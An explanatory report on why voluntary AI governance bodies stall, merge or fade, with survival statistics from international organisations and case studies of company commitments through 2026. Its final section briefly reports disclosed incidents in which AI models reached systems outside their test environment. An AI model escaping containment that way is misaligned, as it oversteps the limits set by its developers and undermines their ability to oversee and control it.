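# Why voluntary AI governance bodies stall, get absorbed, or quietly disappear

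## What are voluntary AI governance bodies, and how do they end?

A voluntary AI governance body is an organisation that guides or checks AI developers, and whose members or subjects take part by choice and can leave without legal penalty. Examples include a company's ethics board, an association of companies that writes shared safety guidance, a committee of experts that advises a minister, a government institute that tests AI models by arrangement with their makers, and a partnership between states. Companies, governments and coalitions have founded dozens of these bodies since 2016, including one that lasted a week and another that has just turned ten.

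These bodies lack a statutory footing. A body has one when legislation sets out its existence, duties and powers, so that only new legislation can remove them. Without it, a body lasts as long as its founders, funders and members support it, and any of them can withdraw without legal penalty. Some bodies have ended publicly through such withdrawals. Others merged into larger organisations, took up different work, or stopped producing anything while their websites stayed up.

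### Four kinds of body

Sorting these bodies by host (the company, ministry or international organisation that houses, staffs or pays for them) is useful because the host is usually the one that can end them.

A single firm hosts each company board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines such a board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". It can sit inside the company or be a separate legal entity tied to it by contract. Microsoft's AETHER committee advises the company's leadership. Meta's Oversight Board has more power because its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram are binding, meaning that Meta has undertaken to comply with them. No statute obliges Meta to keep the board.

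A partnership is a body that several organisations host together. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, according to its tenth-anniversary timeline. It is a multistakeholder body, a term for bodies governed jointly by companies, civil society, academics and sometimes governments. Other partnerships are run only by companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic set up in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models.

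Governments also host voluntary bodies. A ministry can appoint an advisory council or open a research institute without a new law, as Britain did in 2023 with its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. These bodies are voluntary for both sides, since the minister is free to close them and companies are largely free to refuse them access. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that public agencies mostly rely on developers' own reports or on voluntary access agreements.

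The last kind is the intergovernmental partnership. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes formal organisations with a founding document, secretariats that serve a treaty, and informal coalitions of states such as the G7. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was closer to an informal coalition, because no treaty bound its members. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* records that GPAI had 29 members and worked from terms of reference.

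### How a body differs from a pledge, a set of principles and a regulator

In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen divide governance into a function, the mechanisms that serve it, and a body that operates the mechanisms. They use "soft law" to mean norms, codes and standards that can't be enforced the way legislation can. A pledge or a set of principles is soft law, but it may have no body to operate it. Without one, it has no staff or budget, so it can't close and ends only when people stop following it.

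In September 2026 President Trump announced that the heads of the largest American AI companies had signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls and outside audits. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it. Trump also promised a board to oversee AI safety, without saying who would sit on it. The companies' signatures completed the pledge, but the board still had to be set up.

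This distinction also matters when reading the research, because findings about "AI soft law" are mostly about documents and need care when applied to organisations. The largest survey of AI soft law, from Arizona State University, found 634 programmes published by the end of 2019. According to *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of that survey, 344 were recommendations or strategies, 158 were sets of principles, and only 21 were partnerships, although committees appear elsewhere in the data as a means of carrying out a programme.

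A regulator differs in another way, since the firms it regulates cannot opt out and carry on as before. A private body can also be a regulator. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, is funded by the industry and is not part of the government, but it gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a similar body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but without a federal agency behind it. It would be a voluntary body unless a law or an agency later backed it.

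The split between voluntary and binding instruments is starker at the international level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts only one binding instrument, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. Even that convention lets each party choose how to cover the private sector.

### Why founders choose the voluntary form

Defenders of voluntary governance most often cite its speed. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, makes this argument in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). The pacing problem is that a fast technology reaches society before legislators can respond. Marchant recalls people insisting, fifteen years earlier, that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. Voluntary arrangements also cross borders easily,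 and their founders can drop what fails.

According to Chatham House, governments lack the computing power, specialists and legal authority to evaluate private models on their own, so anyone who wants to examine a model needs its developer's cooperation.

Voluntary bodies also form because there is no alternative. When the Frontier Model Forum appeared, *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up* (Zakrzewski and Tiku) reported that Washington was still debating whether it needed an AI regulator at all. The new standards authority has a similar origin. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, and went ahead without that oversight after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

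Reputation is the fourth motive. *Soft law 2.0* treats it as a useful incentive, along with the wish to avoid stricter rules. Video game publishers, for example, created their own rating system to keep the government out of their business. Critics see these motives as a problem. The primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) observes that organisations have often used their internal guidance to argue against binding law, and that internal review committees have been criticised as opaque or ineffective. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), technology industry leaders were still recommending self-regulation and co-regulation in 2019.

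Two criticisms recur in the literature, ethics washing and capture. Ethics washing means using ethics bodies or pledges to look responsible or ward off regulation without changing conduct. Capture means that a body comes to serve the interests of those it was meant to check. Wallach and colleagues come close to alleging capture when they write that leading corporations primarily control the Partnership on AI, that GPAI answers to the interests of the G7, and that neither has got much beyond verbal support for international governance. That looks too harsh on the Partnership, which launched a public database that now holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. Google DeepMind also says it adopted the Partnership's recommendations on sourcing data work. These examples don't establish whether such outputs restrain anyone. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was also sceptical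 about the newest plan, an AI safety organisation backed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding an institution, according to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Both camps accept that companies join partly to keep legislators away. Marchant expects the threat of regulation to make companies comply, and expects courts and insurers to turn good norms into obligations over time, whereas critics expect the threat to fade once the body exists. Marchant concedes that about two-thirds of the 634 programmes had no public mechanism for delivering what they promised, and that guidelines work worst where following them costs a company money, as it often does in AI.

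### From founding to end

A voluntary AI governance body goes through five stages. The first is founding, when someone announces the body, generally in response to a scandal, a new technology or a stalled bill. The second is staffing, when it gets a chair, members, a secretariat and a budget. Google's external advisory council ended at this stage, a week after it was announced, because of objections to some of its members.

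Voluntary governance bodies can take longer than outsiders expect to produce their first outputs. The Partnership on AI held its first full meeting in 2017 and formed working groups in 2018, and the earliest publication on its timeline dates from 2019.

A governance body's independence is tested when its host wants something the body opposes, or acts without consulting it. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned in 2022 after the company announced a plan for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. Some bodies never face such a test, so nobody can say how independent they would have been.

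The last stage is renewal or closure. A few founders include a sunset clause, which sets a date or condition on which the body ends unless someone renews it. Most set no end point, so renewal tends to mean a new budget or strategic plan.

There are five ways for the story to come out.

| Outcome | What happens | A sign an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dissolution | The body ends and no successor takes over its governance | A closed web page; a joint resignation |
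| Absorption | Its staff, name or tasks pass into a larger organisation and its separate governance ends | No separate budget; no membership decisions of its own |
| Mission drift | What it does changes lastingly, away from its founding purpose, while the body survives | A rewritten mandate, sometimes a new name |
| Dormancy | It exists on paper but produces little or nothing; some scholars say "zombie" | A year without publications or meetings |
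| Survival | It goes on with its founding work under its own governance | Fresh outputs; a renewed term or plan |

Each sign can mislead. A web page may vanish in a redesign, and a body may change its name but nothing else. The Partnership on AI would have looked dormant under the publication test in its first two years, so the test makes sense only after a body has begun to publish. Absorption is the best documented ending. When GPAI joined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, the proposal from OECD (2024) covered governance structure, membership, decision-making, budget and branding, which is a good checklist for other mergers.

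The outcomes also do not rank from bad to good. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, a function can outlive the body that performed it if a larger organisation takes it on. A captured body may survive for decades.

### The founding waves, 2016 to 2026

| Period | Bodies founded or announced |
| --- | --- |
| 2016–2019 | Partnership on AI (2016); Microsoft's AETHER committee; Axon's ethics board; Google's external advisory council (2019); the UK's AI Council (2019) |
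| 2020–2022 | Global Partnership on AI (2020); Meta's Oversight Board (2020) |
| 2023–2024 | Frontier Model Forum (2023); AI Safety Institutes in the UK and the US (2023) |
| 2025–2026 | The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI (2025); the US Super Intelligence Force (2026); Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) |

The first wave came during what *Regulatory Markets* describes as the era of "AI ethics", when broad principles and voluntary codes dominated Western discussion. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant report that about 90 per cent of the programmes in their Arizona State database date from 2017 to 2019. They also found that the public sector had created more than a third of the programmes, so they were not all industry self-regulation.

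GPAI led the next wave. France and Canada first conceived of it in 2018 as a scientific panel modelled on the UN's climate panel, but it emerged two years later as a looser partnership. Chatbots and the models behind them set off the 2023 wave. The latest wave grew out of several American proposals. Thomas (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, suggested a federally supervised self-regulator in April 2026. Google published its own version in June, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, called for another in July. By 15 September, OpenAI was saying publicly that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and commissioned a report on AI risk, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the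 Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

### Why the endings are hard to count

Voluntary AI governance bodies are launched with press releases, but their endings seldom get the same publicity. News outlets in America, Europe and Asia covered the planned standards authority while its backers were still discussing who might run it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* prompted much of that coverage. When a body ends, its host has little to gain from announcing it, and if the body gradually became inactive, reporters have no specific event or date to cover.

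The cases in the literature are therefore a skewed sample. Schuett and colleagues give two examples of failed ethics boards, Google's council and Axon's board, and both ended in public disputes. A board that met less and less often until its members drifted away would be much harder to find and cite. Anyone who reasons from the famous cases will probably overestimate how often these bodies end because of disputes, and underestimate how often they end because they lost their budget or their sponsor changed jobs.

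Quiet successes also go unrecorded. If an internal committee persuades its company to drop a bad product, the public may never hear of the product or the committee. Bodies that survive write their own histories. The Partnership on AI's timeline lists ten years of achievements but no failed projects or member departures.

Crowding makes these problems worse. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes how soft-law efforts in AI have multiplied until they overlap and compete with one another. With so many bodies, one can become inactive without many people noticing.

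Calculating a reliable death rate for these bodies would require listing every one at its founding and checking on each years later. The Arizona State database comes closest to such a list, but it catalogues mostly documents, and its search stopped at the end of 2019.

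## How often do comparable bodies outside AI die or go dormant?

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations that began between 1815 and 2005. States had founded them by treaty, and each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ended, although most theories in political science predicted that such organisations would last.

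That figure is based on a broad definition of death. An organisation counts as dead if its members dissolve it, if its treaty expires, if it merges into or is replaced by another organisation, or if it goes ten years without a full meeting or any other sign of activity, which lawyers call desuetude. Successor organisations replaced 61 of the 218, members dissolved 58, 48 fell into desuetude, and 40 merged with other organisations. Only four ended because their treaties expired.

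So almost half of the dead organisations passed at least some of their work to another one. Counting only those that were dissolved, expired or fell into disuse gives 110 deaths, or about a fifth of the 561. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) also leaves out replacements and mergers. It uses a newer version of the same database and counts 140 deaths among 534 organisations, or 26 per cent.

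The organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data that ended had lasted 23 years on average. All 561 organisations in the data were founded at least ten years before it stops in 2015, and 47 of them ended within ten years of their founding, so about 8 per cent of treaty organisations end in their first decade. A twenty-year rate can't be calculated the same way, because organisations founded as late as 2000 had not existed for twenty years by 2015.

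### Survival curves and hazard rates

Survival analysis, which medical researchers also use, deals with this problem. The hazard rate is the share of bodies alive at a given age that end during the next period. A survival curve shows the share of all bodies expected to reach each age.

Suppose a researcher has records of 100 bodies, 20 of which end in their first ten years. Of the 80 that reach age ten, 30 have only just done so and have no later records, so the researcher can follow only 50 through the second decade. Ten of those end and 40 reach age twenty, but 20 of the 40 have only just done so, and their records stop there.

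| Age | Bodies watched | Endings | Hazard rate | Share surviving the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 years | 100 | 20 | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 80% |
| 10–20 years | 50 | 10 | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 80% × 80% = 64% |
| 20–30 years | 20 | 1 | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% | 64% × 95% = 61% |

Simply counting the 31 endings would give a survival rate of 69 per cent. The survival curve gives a lower thirty-year rate, 61 per cent, because it doesn't count bodies younger than thirty years as having survived that long.

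Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the share of organisations still alive falls fastest in their first three decades and levels off at around fifty years. This may be partly because weak organisations die early and leave the strong ones behind. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, estimated a median survival time of about 65 years in a sample of 150 organisations. That is compatible with an average age at death of 23, because the average covers only organisations that have already died.

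These researchers use a Cox proportional hazards model to find out which traits matter. The model estimates how much a trait multiplies the hazard at every age when other traits stay the same. A ratio of 2 means that bodies with the trait end at twice the rate of otherwise similar bodies, and a ratio of 0.5 means half the rate.

### What raises or lowers the risk

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, each additional member state is associated with an about 3 per cent lower hazard of the organisation ending. This may be partly because successful organisations attract members. A diverse membership also seems to help, as 28 per cent of organisations with a global membership ended, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. A war or slump that could ruin a regional body leaves a global one with members elsewhere that still need it.

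Technical and scientific organisations had a risk of dying at any given time about 40 per cent below that of economic ones. Once countries have built a shared standard for post or radio into their own systems, abandoning the organisation behind it is expensive. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, at the start of the First World War, 16 had disappeared by 1929, including six of the ten economic ones but only two of the nineteen technical ones. The survivors had an average of 14 members in 1914, and those that disappeared had 7.

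The evidence that a broad mandate helps organisations survive is weaker. General-purpose organisations survived somewhat better over the two centuries, but *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found no significant protective effect in the two periods it examined most closely, one turbulent and one calm.

This companion paper finds that external shocks such as wars and depressions are a leading immediate cause of the clustering of deaths in time. Between 1939 and 1949 organisations died at a rate of 27 per cent a decade, compared with 6 per cent between 1979 and 1988. More than half of those under ten years old ended during the war period. But from 1989 to 1998, when the Cold War order broke up, organisations under ten fared better than average, with a death rate of about 10 per cent compared with 18 per cent overall.

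Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's case studies help explain why similar shocks have different results. The Bank for International Settlements opened in 1930 to handle German war reparations and lost that task two years later. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference called for its liquidation. It survived partly because it had a second task, cooperation among central banks, whose governors lobbied to keep the bank open, and partly because it could finance itself without governments. The International Copyright Organization closed in 1971 after developing countries and copyright exporters clashed over the rules, even though its 14 member states on four continents and fairly technical subject had made it look safer than the bank.

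Debre and Dijkstra put much less weight on shocks. Their 150 organisations included 36 that had died, 16 that had been replaced and 9 that had joined another organisation. Wars between members, falling national income and shifts in power did not predict death. Flexible treaties didn't help either, although negotiators include withdrawal and amendment clauses so that an organisation can adapt. Majority voting, however, was associated with a higher risk of death in the first years and a lower risk later.

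Having a secretariat of more than 50 people did predict survival. Debre and Dijkstra's coefficients imply that an organisation with a large staff faced about a quarter of a small one's risk of dying over the whole period since 1815, and about a ninth since 1945. Only four organisations with large staffs died in their sample, three of them after German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War respectively. They therefore accept that shocks can kill large organisations, but argue that shocks mostly kill small ones.

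The staff effect may be overstated. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small when the literature gave no sign of a sizeable bureaucracy. Some failed organisations may therefore have been coded as small only because little was written about them, which would exaggerate the protection that staff provide. States may also give more staff to organisations that they already mean to keep.

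International organizations usually survive the loss of a member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) found that about one in six withdrawals between 1815 and 2014 was followed by the organization's death, but that the exit of any one state did not change the risk. The risk rose when a larger share of the members left. The League of Nations, for example, shrank from 58 members to 23 before it dissolved. The departure of a region's dominant power was associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members then made reforms, and many of these powers later returned.

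### Measuring dormancy

An organisation can avoid a ten-year silence while achieving very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) uses a finer measure for international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. Living organisations met at least once a year and made some progress on their mandates. "Zombies" kept their offices open and operated at least semi-regularly but fell short of their goals. Dead organisations never met and showed no activity, even if they still existed in name. About 52 per cent were alive, nearly 38 per cent zombies and 10 per cent dead.

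Dormant organisations therefore outnumbered dead ones by almost four to one. The proportion depends on what counts as progress, and economic organisations often set ambitious goals, such as removing trade barriers across a region. Gray links an organisation's vitality to whether its secretariat can attract talented staff and make policy without constant approval from member states.

The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among North African states, shows how hard these bodies are to classify. Its meetings stopped in 1994, and Gray records that it next met in full in 2012. By the ten-year rule, it died and was later revived. Dijkstra and Debre, however, write that it has not met since 2007, and they list it as dead although its secretariat still operates. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own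 past record, so that a body that has always met rarely is not judged by the standard of a busy one.

### The Johannesburg partnerships

For bodies that members can leave at will, a closer comparison than treaty organisations is the set of voluntary partnerships promoted by the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. These partnerships were between governments, international organisations, companies and civil society, and more than 340 eventually registered with the United Nations.

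Pattberg and Widerberg (2015) report in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* that about 38 per cent of the partnerships they studied had little or no measurable output more than five years after launch. Among those that did produce something, 42 per cent (86 partnerships) were doing work with no direct relation to their stated goals. Altogether, 211 partnerships, more than three-fifths of the total, were inactive, had no output or were doing something other than what they had announced.

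Many of the partnerships had hardly become organisations. Only 30 per cent seemed to have staff, 23 per cent had office space and 15 per cent had a budget plan. By 2015 the register had shrunk to 196 entries, although a partnership can leave the register and carry on. Companies had contributed less money than the summit's organisers hoped. *Thinking Globally and Acting Locally*, an early assessment by Hale and Mauzerall, found that less than 1 per cent of the funding came from the private sector and most came from governments.

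Voluntary bodies can succeed. Pattberg and Widerberg name the GAVI Alliance, which widens access to vaccines, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets forestry standards, as highly effective partnerships.

### How far the rates carry over to AI bodies

If AI bodies ended as rarely as treaty organisations, about one in twelve would be gone within ten years. Of seven prominent AI bodies that date from 2016 to 2020, Google's external advisory council closed, Axon's ethics board lost most of its members, and the Global Partnership on AI merged into the OECD. Three in seven is a much higher rate, but the famous cases are a skewed sample.

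Still, AI bodies probably end more often than treaty organisations do. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excludes bodies created by existing organisations, but cites evidence that these offshoots died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. Company boards and many government institutes are created in much the same way. A single executive or minister can close one, whereas dissolving a treaty organisation usually requires states to agree.

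Dijkstra and Debre found that 10 per cent of major organisations had died, compared with 33 per cent of minor ones. They call an organisation major if its members include at least half of the world's states, if it has strong powers such as a court, or if it has at least 50 staff. Most AI bodies would be minor by this test, though a well-staffed government institute could qualify as major. The 33 per cent built up over as much as two centuries, so it is a poor guide to the next five years.

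The finding that organisations survive single withdrawals is less reassuring for AI governance bodies, which can have very few members. The Frontier Model Forum began with four companies, so two exits would have halved its membership, while a global treaty organisation would have lost only a small fraction of its members.

Technical organisations last because many countries have come to depend on their standards. AI developers probably do not yet depend on any voluntary body to that degree, so an institute that tests AI models might not last as long. Even among technical organisations, 29 per cent ended during the Great Depression, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suspects a shortage of funds. An AI body that relies on a few companies or one ministry for money could face a similar shortage, even if its work is useful and uncontroversial.

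Competition from other AI bodies may matter less than expected. Debre and Dijkstra found at most a weak link between the number of organisations in a field and the risk that one would be replaced, and no link with the risk that one would die. But their data cover treaty organisations, and a company can drop a voluntary forum for a rival much more easily than a state can negotiate a new treaty.

The Johannesburg results probably overstate the risk for the best-known AI bodies. Registering a partnership was easy, and most of those on the list had no visible staff or office. A company board with appointed members and a working secretariat is already more developed than many of them were. The results apply better to AI partnerships that governments or companies announce at a summit without assigning anyone to run them.

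Like Gray's study, they also suggest that dormant AI bodies will outnumber those that formally close. The ten-year rule can't yet show whether this is true, because a body that became inactive in 2020 would not count as dead until 2030. Gray's test of a yearly meeting and some progress on the mandate would work now for bodies that publish their meetings and outputs. An outsider would need a company's help to apply the test to a company board that meets in private.

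## Can a body without legal powers make companies keep their promises?

A voluntary body can survive for decades without changing how its members behave. Most work through promises. A company agrees to test its models, publish its results or follow a code, and its membership is a signal to outsiders that it is doing so. Whether outsiders should believe this depends largely on what the company would gain by breaking its word.

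### The credibility problem

A company may have to delay a launch or hire a bigger safety team to keep a promise. If it breaks the promise, it may lose customers, anger its staff or attract attention from legislators, but only if somebody finds out. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise that the company would be better off breaking. A regulator can use inspections and fines to make breaking it less attractive. A voluntary body usually can't demand documents from a member or fine it, and if it expels a member, it loses a fee and often a famous name.

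Suppose a body's members promise to spend several weeks testing each new model before release. The boost to a company's reputation from membership is worth $6 million per model. One careful company already does most of the testing, so keeping the promise would cost it only $1 million more. For a careless company, the delay would cost $10 million. A member that skips the tests and gets caught loses $20 million in business. The body has no inspectors, so offenders are caught only through leaks and journalists, and only one in ten is caught. The expected loss from skipping the tests is therefore $2 million.

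| Choice | Careful company ($ million) | Careless company ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Join and test | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Join and skip the tests, 10% chance of discovery | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Join and skip the tests, 80% chance of discovery | 6 − 16 = −10 | 6 − 16 = −10 |

With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, both companies join. Only the careful one tests, but customers see both as members in good standing. A scheme that can't screen its members attracts the least suitable companies, which economists call adverse selection. If the careless company also has the worse reputation, membership is probably worth more than $6 million to it, and it will be keener to join than the careful one.

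The value of membership may then fall, perhaps to $3 million, because customers paid in the belief that members test their models and have now learned that only half do. The careful company's gain drops from $5 million to $2 million even though it kept its word. The careless company still comes out $1 million ahead, so it stays.

Inspections that catch 80 per cent of offenders would keep the careless company out, and customers could again learn something about a company from its membership. But the careless company still wouldn't test its models unless staying out also became expensive. If customers and insurers avoided non-members, costing each non-member $5 million, the careless company would lose less by joining and testing than by staying out.

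These figures are invented, and the example leaves out managers who keep promises because they think they should. It still gives two testable predictions. Members of a scheme without inspections should behave no better than non-members, and perhaps worse, but they should keep the promises that cost them little.

### Responsible Care

The best-known test comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. In the late 1980s the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to accept. Members assessed their own progress in the early years, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

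Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of toxic pollution. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. This let them separate the question of who joined from the question of what happened afterwards.

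The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers. Pollution fell across the industry during those years, but members reduced theirs more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

The codes covered more than emissions, so members may have improved in areas that the register doesn't record, such as transport safety. Non-members may also have copied the codes, which would narrow the measured gap between the two groups but wouldn't easily explain why members fell behind. More likely, membership relieved some of the outside pressure on the firms that had the most cleaning up to do.

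Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four trade association programmes. They found less evidence of adverse selection in the forest and paper industry's programme, which could expel members that broke its rules. The chemical association eventually made independent certification compulsory.

### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

Responsible Care belonged to the industry alone. Multistakeholder bodies give campaigners and other outsiders a share in governance, partly to avoid Responsible Care's weakness. The non-profit MSI Integrity spent about a decade studying whether this works. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), it reviewed 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies in fields such as mining, farming and clothing. They included the Forest Stewardship Council, which Pattberg and Widerberg count as a highly effective partnership.

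MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had not held companies to account for abuses, protected the people affected or given victims a remedy. It did find them useful as places where companies and campaigners could learn from each other and build some trust. The initiatives fell short partly because companies had a strong position in their governance, while the workers and communities the standards were meant to protect seldom had a seat.

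Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where MSI Integrity began, replied that some initiatives had real accountability mechanisms. The two positions are compatible, because those initiatives are exceptions to the general record. Somebody designing a new body can learn more from the exceptions, since they show that a voluntary body can hold its members to account. A legislator deciding whether to rely on a body that doesn't yet exist should give more weight to the general record.

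The review is weaker evidence than King and Lenox's study in one respect, because it mainly examines how the initiatives were designed and run and doesn't estimate how their members would have behaved without them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, publishing what their models can and cannot do, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

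Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did the monitoring themselves. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording, then looked for evidence in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. The two agreed in 76 per cent of the 480 cases, and the whole team discussed the rest.

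The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied more between promises than between companies.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
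| Protect model weights (at least one of three measures) | 5 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

This is roughly what the payoff example predicts. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also a way of advertising them. Wang and colleagues make the same point about market incentives. Far fewer showed that they had given a safety team power over a launch or let a government agency examine their models. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. (The paper also prints a figure of 22.9 per cent, but the lower one fits the company scores it reports.)

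The indicators measure published evidence, so a score of 53 per cent doesn't mean that the companies broke nearly half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company with excellent security might have good reason to keep quiet about it, but this hurts credibility because outsiders can't tell that company from one with poor security and nothing to publish.

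The scoring was lenient in other places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, several because they made no such products. The average for that commitment was 92 per cent across all 16 companies and 84 per cent among the eight it applied to.

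One finding seems to contradict the Responsible Care study. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum were the six highest scorers, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The scoring favoured them slightly, because the researchers awarded one of the 30 points largely on the basis of Forum membership, but one point can't account for a gap that size.

The Forum may have helped by publishing technical reports on how to carry out such commitments. But from the start it admitted only companies that built the most advanced models and could show a commitment to safety, so its members would probably have scored well anyway. If so, the Forum avoided adverse selection through its entry conditions. The study can't separate the two explanations because it has no scores from before the companies signed.

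Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and apply only to companies for which they make sense. They also want companies to make verification possible, for example by publishing a report, six months after signing, on what they have done. The report could also state which practices were new, which would begin to show whether the promise had changed anything.

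### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can also rewrite a promise before it has to keep it. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, but it was more specific and potentially much more expensive than anything in the White House commitments.

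In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. The revised policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

Critics can fairly say that the promise disappeared just as keeping it was becoming expensive, which is when a promise matters. Anthropic has a serious defence, which is that if one careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may make nobody safer. Both arguments rest on the fact that a company loses much less by pausing if its competitors have to pause too. A voluntary body could coordinate such a pause only if every leading developer joined and stayed, but each would profit from carrying on while the others paused.

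Anthropic did announce the change, so customers, staff and legislators could respond to it. An unannounced lapse would have been harder to detect. Still, if a company writes its own promise and can amend it at will, outsiders should treat that promise as a statement of the company's current intentions.

### The June 2026 executive order

American policy on testing AI models before release has gone from mandatory to voluntary. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. The 2023 commitments stayed in place because they did not depend on the order.

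On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes its main mechanism as a voluntary government review, before release, of what the order calls "covered frontier models". By early August, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were taking part in a framework based on the order, which allows testing up to 30 days before a model reaches the public.

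Government testing addresses one weakness of the 2023 commitments, because the tester examines the model directly instead of relying on the developer's description. Taking part is still optional, and a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay away. If all its rivals take part, its absence may look suspicious, but only if the public knows which models were reviewed. The tester also may not be independent. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

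### The White House accord of September 2026

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

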